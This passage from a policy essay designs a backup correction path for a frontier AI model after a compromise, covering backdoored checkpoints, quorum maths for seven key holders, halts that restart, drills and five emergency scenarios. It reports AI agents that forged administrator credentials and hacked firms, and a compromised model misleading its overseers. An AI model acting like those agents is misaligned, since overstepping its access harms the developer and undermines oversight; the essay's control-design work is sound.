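The expected loss from using this checkpoint is then about 51 days, less than for any older checkpoint, even one that also passes the scan. But if the intruder planted something that the scanner catches only 35.5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the checkpoint was altered only to about 14%, and an older checkpoint is again the better choice. The developer won't know which figure applies, because that depends on what the intruder planted.

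### Returning the model to service

Switching to an older version can be quick when nobody doubts that it is sound. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to return to the previous GPT-4o, partly because it wanted to keep the service stable. It had finished releasing the faulty update only three days before the rollback began, knew which update was to blame, and still controlled all its systems. It therefore didn't have to work out when an intruder had arrived or whether the old version was safe. After a compromise, those two tasks could take weeks, so 24 hours is a reasonable guess only for the final switch.

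The same episode shows that testing can miss faults. Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. If these tests could miss a fault that nobody was hiding, they would be unlikely to catch one that an intruder had hidden. OpenAI later promised to let concerns like the testers' block a launch, and planned to try some updates on volunteers first.

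The developer could also release a restored model to volunteers first, without giving it access to the internet or to the developer's training and monitoring systems. These restrictions limit the damage that a backdoor could do, but they probably won't reveal it, because a few thousand users may never type the trigger.

Staff can then repeat the legitimate changes made since the checkpoint. An approval dated after the tampering began isn't enough to justify repeating a change, because the intruder could have given it. Staff also have to rerun their tests, since retraining on the same data won't produce exactly the same model. They should prepare security fixes before the model goes back to the public, because outsiders may have discovered the old version's weaknesses in the meantime.

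When restoring the model, staff should leave out anything the altered model wrote, including its conversations with users and any training examples it produced. Lamerton and Roger mention research in which behavioural traits passed between models through data that seemed innocuous, so staff can't rely on reading the examples to decide which are safe.

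## Designing a backup correction path for a frontier model

A backup correction path could include the power to halt a model, restore a sound copy of it, or decide who runs it afterwards. Its designers have to settle what triggers it, who holds its powers, how many holders must agree, how long to wait before each step, how people can contest it, when it ends, and how the holders practise using it.

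### What the backup may do, and what sets it off

The holders of a backup correction path could be given the power to halt a model, restore it, or name a new correction authority. Halting the model requires only a cloud provider that will obey them. Restoring it requires a copy of the weights, hardware, staff, and a checkpoint they have reason to trust. Naming a new authority requires the cloud provider to take orders from then on from a party it doesn't know. Each power is more dangerous than the one before, so a cautious developer might grant only the power to halt. But if the developer has gone bankrupt, a backup that can only halt the model leaves it off permanently.

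A halted model may also start running again, because cloud software often restarts services that have stopped. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) analysed by hand a small invented system of five AI agents with different permissions. People could stop a program and see that it had stopped, but it could start again as long as one agent kept the authority to restart it. A halt order should therefore cancel the authority to restart the model before or at the same time as it stops the model, and should cover copies running under other names. Sahoo and Shenk also point out that cloud providers have an incentive to restart services automatically if their pay depends on keeping those services available. The developer's contract with the provider should make an exception for a halt.

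The holders shouldn't be free to invent reasons for acting. The developer could publish a list of conditions beforehand, which might include:

- weights on the servers that don't match any version the reviewers approved
- three days without the signed message that the developer normally sends each day
- a request for help from the developer, confirmed out-of-band
- a bankruptcy filing

Any of these would entitle the holders to meet, but they would still have to judge whether to act. The missing message covers cases where the developer has collapsed and can't report it.

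### Powers to block a model, and what restoring one takes

Governments can already block a frontier model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had three powers over developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and require changes (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under the third power, the Commission may ask a developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

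All of these requests go to the developer. A thief in control of the developer's systems could ignore them, and a fine puts little pressure on a company that can't pay its debts. The Commission might ask for an older version of the model to reduce a risk, but the developer would have to supply it, because Article 93 gives the Commission no means to restore a model itself.

The Commission may soon test these powers. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month over AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases.

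The United States can act faster, as it did when it ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026. But when the government lifted the order, Anthropic was able to restore the models itself because it still had the weights, staff and servers.

American rules on how developers control their models are mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It includes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.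 Legislation had largely stalled, but Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) expected that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

Those principles come from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and pace frontier development more generally. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a model's release, or its training or use inside the company. The forecaster Eli Lifland supported that power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), but expected disputed judgement calls because the science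 of assessing these risks is still immature.

One of Amodei's ideas is to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a much more capable new model to improve later models. This would make recovery easier, though that isn't its purpose. If someone had tampered with the new model and the developer discovered it during the wait, the developer would have fewer later models to check.

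*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control of AI, distinguishes having the authority to order a correction from still having a workable alternative. A ministry may have the legal right to leave a cloud provider but be unable to, because it would have to rewrite its software, move its data and retrain its staff. Similarly, a government with the authority to block and correct a compromised model also needs an alternative, such as a clean checkpoint and people who can run it.

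Developers' documents cover parts of the problem. OpenAI has published deadlines for responding to alerts and an account of how it contained its agents in July 2026, but in both, its own staff give the orders. A recovery plan for a compromised developer would also have to name the people who act when the staff can't, and say which copies of the model those people may restore and how cloud providers would recognise them as authorised.

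### Who could hold it

A separate group inside the company knows the systems best and could act within minutes. It would help against a single rogue employee or a misbehaving agent. But Sahoo and Shenk call a recovery path independent only if the people or systems it guards against can't modify, impersonate or revoke anything it relies on. A group that uses the company's login system isn't independent by that definition. The group would also lose its staff if the company went bankrupt.

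Unlike a security team, a board of directors can dismiss executives. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must make sure that news of serious risks reaches them. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that companies whose AI systems modify themselves should treat control of those systems as a matter for the board. But directors don't usually audit technology themselves, so they depend on reports from managers, who may be the problem. The legal pressure on directors is also modest, because shareholders who sue them have to show bad faith. Delaware courts dismissed such a claim against directors of SolarWinds, whose software updates intruders had used to attack its customers. A trust with its own money and technical advisers could be more independent and outlast the company.

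Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic, according to Amodei, and OpenAI has announced a similar arrangement. They can test a model, but they may not know how to run one for millions of users. A custodian that stores the weights and runs them in an emergency would complement their skills. The evaluators' access also makes them a target for attackers. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of these evaluators with banking regulators, whose findings matter because the government can impose serious penalties. A contract could provide some of the missing enforcement power by requiring the cloud provider to halt the model when the holders of the backup authority order it.

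Government bodies have legal force but often lack experts. Christoph describes the EU unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. A report he cites recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Government bodies also act at very different speeds. The Commerce Department's order took effect within a day, while the Commission was still assessing replies about five months after the attack on Hugging Face. An investigation is slower than an emergency order, but a government with few experts would struggle to judge an emergency quickly.

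| Holder | Independence | Competence | Speed | Scope for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate group inside the company | Low, because it shares managers, logins and money | High | Minutes | Executives can direct it |
| Board or trust | Partial, because it relies on managers' reports | Low without its own technical staff | Hours to days | It may take sides in a dispute over who runs the company |
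| Outside evaluator or custodian | Good if the developer can't cut off its funding | High for the work it already does | Hours, if it has staff on call | Small organisations are easier to pressure |
| Government body | High from the developer, low from politics | Limited by a shortage of experts | A day for an order, months for an inquiry | Wide, because it can compel people |
| Mixed group | High if its members share little | Depends on whom it can call on | Up to a few days | Hard to corrupt, easier to stall |

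A developer could have both a mixed group and an internal one. The mixed group is the best choice for the more dangerous powers, since no employer or government can use them alone. The internal group is better for the first hour of an emergency because nobody else can act fast enough.

### How many holders must agree

Suppose there are seven holders. Each can be reached within 48 hours with probability 0.9, and each is corrupt with probability 0.05, independently of the others. If five must agree, the chance of gathering enough is

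21(0.9)<sup>5</sup>(0.1)<sup>2</sup> + 7(0.9)<sup>6</sup>(0.1) + (0.9)<sup>7</sup> ≈ 97.4%

Replacing 0.9 with 0.05 and 0.1 with 0.95 in the same formula gives a chance of about six in a million that five or more are corrupt.

| Holders needed | Chance of gathering them within 48 hours | Chance that enough are corrupt to act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.98% | 3.8 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 1.9 in 10,000 |
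| 5 | 97.4% | 6 in a million |
| 6 | 85.0% | 1 in 10 million |

Requiring five holders to approve an order is a reasonable compromise, but it lets any three block every order. The chance that at least three are corrupt is 3.8 in 1,000, so an attacker is far more likely to be able to prevent a rescue than to give a false order.

Shared dependencies quickly reduce these probabilities. Suppose three holders live in one country, and there is a 10% chance that a court or government there forbids them to act. A ban would leave only four holders, one too few, so the chance of gathering five falls to 0.9 × 97.4%, or about 88%. If only two lived there, the other five could still act if all were available, and the chance would be about 94%.

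A shared employer also makes corruption easier. If three holders work for the same organisation, and there is a 1% chance that it orders all three to sign, the chance of a false order rises from six in a million to about 146 in a million, because once those three sign, an attacker needs only two of the other four. Shared software can be worse. If all seven use the same signing program, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker has altered it to show one order and sign another, the chance of a false order is about 1 in 1,000.

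No more than two holders should therefore share an employer, a country or a signing program, which means recruiting from at least four countries. Holders should also avoid using the model they oversee to read the evidence or draft their orders, because a compromised model could mislead all of them in the same way.

An emergency can also make several holders unreachable at once. An attacker can strike on a public holiday, or begin by disrupting the holders' phones. Sahoo and Shenk note that a system that survives each of two failures separately may not survive both together, so the designers should test combinations of failures.

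### An illustration with seven holders

The following design is invented. Its waiting times and limits show how the choices fit together, and a real developer might reasonably change most of them.

The seven holders are:

- one safety specialist from the developer
- two people from different evaluators
- one from a custodian
- one from a trust
- two from the technical agencies of different governments

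Each of the seven key holders has a signing device used for nothing else. The cloud providers keep the seven public keys in a part of their systems that the developer's administrators can't change. The developer can replace a holder only if five of the seven also sign, so a thief with only the developer's credentials can't remove any of the holders.

Three adjudicators, none of them holders, hear objections. The developer and the holders choose them together before any dispute.

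| Order | Signatures | Wait | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the model | Five of seven | None | Lasts 14 days, and five holders can renew it once |
| Restore a checkpoint | Five of seven | Seven days, or up to 14 if somebody objects | Only a checkpoint on an outside register before the alarm |
| Replace the correction authority | Five of seven | 21 days | Works once, and replaces the seven holders too |

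The halt takes effect at once. The developer can appeal immediately, but all three adjudicators must agree to end a halt early. If two were enough, and each adjudicator had a 0.05 probability of being corrupt, a thief would have about a 7 in 1,000 chance of getting the halt lifted this way, far higher than the chance of corrupting five holders. Requiring all three lowers the chance to about 1 in 8,000. After day 28, two adjudicators can extend the halt, but only until someone has confirmed the identity of the developer's officers and replaced their credentials.

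The cloud providers refuse a second halt within a year unless two adjudicators also sign it, so the holders can't keep a model off by halting it repeatedly. However, an attacker could exploit this rule by provoking a needless halt and then striking when the next one would be slower.

To restore the model, the holders publish the hash of the checkpoint they have chosen and their reasons, and the model stays off until the restoration. An outside body keeps the register, so neither a thief nor the holders can add a new checkpoint to it. If somebody objects, the adjudicators have a week to rule. If they don't rule in time, the restoration goes ahead, so that an attacker can't block it by disabling the adjudicators. Five corrupt holders could still bring back an old version with known weaknesses, so the restored model starts with few users and no internet access.

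Replacing the correction authority is the most dangerous step, so if anyone objects, the change fails unless two adjudicators approve it. Unlike in other steps, the adjudicators' silence blocks the change. The holders must choose the new authority from a list that the developer filed in advance and reviews every year. Like a contingency key, this power can be used only once, and using it means its holders are replaced too. The bodies that nominated the seven outgoing holders also nominate their successors, so the outgoing holders can't choose their friends. Each new holder also signs the handover.

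In a full recovery, an evaluator might raise an alarm on day 0, and five holders might halt the model by day 2. Investigators would take ten days to choose a checkpoint, and the holders would publish it on day 12. The wait would end on day 19 if nobody objects and by day 26 if someone does. Users would be without the model for two and a half to three and a half weeks.

### Rehearsing the plan

The holders should practise each power separately. Four times a year, someone calls all seven without warning and records who responds within 48 hours with proof that their signing device works. Twice a year, the holders halt a small test model at every cloud provider, and staff check that it stays off. Once a year, the custodian restores a real checkpoint on spare machines with no internet connection, and the holders work through a handover on paper.

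Some of the drills should contain a false order. An organiser might send the holders a convincing request with the wrong hash, or phone them using an imitation of the voice of the developer's chief executive, and count how many sign. Holders who practise only with genuine orders learn to sign quickly, which helps an attacker.

Drills give only a rough estimate of how often holders answer. Calling seven holders four times a year produces 28 results a year. If 25 of those calls are answered, the 95% confidence interval for the true response rate is about 72% to 98%. At 72%, the chance of gathering five holders falls to 69%. Confirming the 90% assumed above would take several years of drills, and holders who answer on quiet weekdays may not answer during a widespread attack.

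The developer should publish the results, including the failures, and replace holders who repeatedly don't answer. It should also set a deadline for the custodian to successfully restore a checkpoint. If the custodian misses the deadline, the developer should stop describing the restoration power as available.

### Running the design against five emergencies

In one scenario, an outside intruder steals administrators' credentials on a Monday morning, copies the weights, and loads an altered model onto the developer's servers. On Tuesday an embedded evaluator notices that the hash of the running weights isn't an approved one. Five holders sign a halt by Thursday morning. The intruder poses as the developer to appeal but can't pass an identity check through a separate channel. The holders restore an older checkpoint two or three weeks later. The design recovers the service but does nothing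 about the stolen copy of the weights.

If a rogue insider is an engineer who changes a prompt at night, as happened at xAI, the developer's own staff should handle it, because they can reverse the change long before the seven holders could meet. The holders matter if the insider is senior enough to give those staff orders. If a chief executive told engineers to bypass the reviewers, five outsiders could stop the executive without the safety specialist's signature. But if the insider had been poisoning the training data for a year, every recent checkpoint on the register might be bad.

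Misbehaving AI agents like the ones that forged administrator credentials at OpenAI can do a great deal in 48 hours, so the developer's internal group has to respond first. The holders become useful if the agents have locked that group out. Their order must also cancel the agents' authority to restart anything. Restoring an earlier checkpoint may not help, because ordinary training could have caused the fault in every checkpoint. The holders would then have to go back to an earlier generation of the model or wait for someone to retrain the current one.

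**Insolvency.** The developer runs out of money, its staff leave, and the cloud provider stops the model because nobody is paying, so no halt is necessary. After three days without the developer's signed message, the holders meet, and they can appoint a new authority from the list 21 days after publishing their choice. But the new authority doesn't legally own the weights just because the cloud provider recognises its signature. A bankruptcy court may want to sell them to pay creditors, and could forbid the transfer. The developer would need to settle this in its contracts while still solvent, and even then a court might disagree.

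In a leadership dispute, two groups of executives each claim to run the company, and both ask the holders for recognition. The holders should leave that decision to the board and the courts, but they can halt the model if one group tries to retrain it before the dispute is over. The developer's specialist should abstain, so five of the other six holders would have to be available, and the chance of that is about 89%. If two holders had ties to the company and abstained, all five of the others would have to be available, and the chance would drop to 59%. Because the holders can replace the correction authority, each group has a reason to lobby them, so the rules should forbid replacing it until a court has ruled.

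### Where the design fails

In the theft, the holders act about three days too late to prevent the copying, and they can't stop the stolen copy afterwards. A faster committee wouldn't help if the intruder needed only an hour. Better protection of the weights helps more against theft than any backup does.

The design also depends on cloud providers that are separate from the developer. A developer with its own data centres could let an outside company operate the system that checks signatures, but the developer's administrators might still find a way to load weights without it.

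The holders may have the right to restore a model but no means of doing it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the authority to override very powerful AI in government must belong to identifiable human institutions, and that using this authority must not require abilities they lack. Seven people with signing devices can't run a frontier model, so they need a custodian with machines, engineers, and a contract that continues if the developer stops paying.

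Keeping one copy running is fairly cheap. At a hypothetical price of $3 per chip per hour, the recommended minimum of 64 chips for Kimi K3 would cost about $415,000 for 90 days, excluding engineers' salaries. Serving all the developer's ordinary customers would take far more hardware, so the custodian could keep a reduced service running for hospitals and other critical users but would probably have to turn everyone else away. Retraining the model would be far beyond the custodian's means, so the new correction authority would have to be another developer or a government with large computing resources. There are few of either, and most of the developers are competitors.

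### Objections

Critics may say that a backup creates the concentration of power it was meant to guard against. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand, as the Arbitrum council's did. Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that uncontrolled power over others is a form of domination even if its holder never uses it. A developer acting alone already has such power over its model, and the design at least lets other people interrupt it. Deadlines, adjudicators and public notice limit the holders' own powers. This reply is less convincing for the power to replace the correction authority. A developer that wasn't confident in its nominating bodies could leave that power out and accept that the model might stay off after a bankruptcy.

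A government that disliked a model's answers could also use an emergency as a pretext and press the holders to declare the model compromised. Sahoo and Shenk warn that safeguards like the ones they propose can concentrate power in emergency committees. The backup adds little to this danger when it is used for a halt, because a government can order one directly, as the events of June 2026 showed. The danger is greater for a change of authority, which would give a government's chosen company lasting control. Having holders from four countries would make that difficult, but another order against foreign nationals, like the one in June, could stop most of them from inspecting the model they were meant to restore. They could still sign a halt, since that requires no access to the model.

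The hardest objection to answer is that the plan could create false confidence. A developer with an impressive plan might spend less on its own security, and a regulator might ask fewer questions. Rost finds that seemingly independent checks can weaken together when they all depend on the same ability to oversee a system. Here, the evaluators, holders and adjudicators might all rely on evidence from the developer's monitoring, and if an intruder had altered it, none of them would act. Published drills would expose a plan that existed only on paper but would be less likely to expose a shared blind spot, so at least one source of evidence should come from outside the developer, such as the cloud provider's own record of which weights it is running. Comparing hashes takes little skill and could begin before anyone had agreed on the seven holders.
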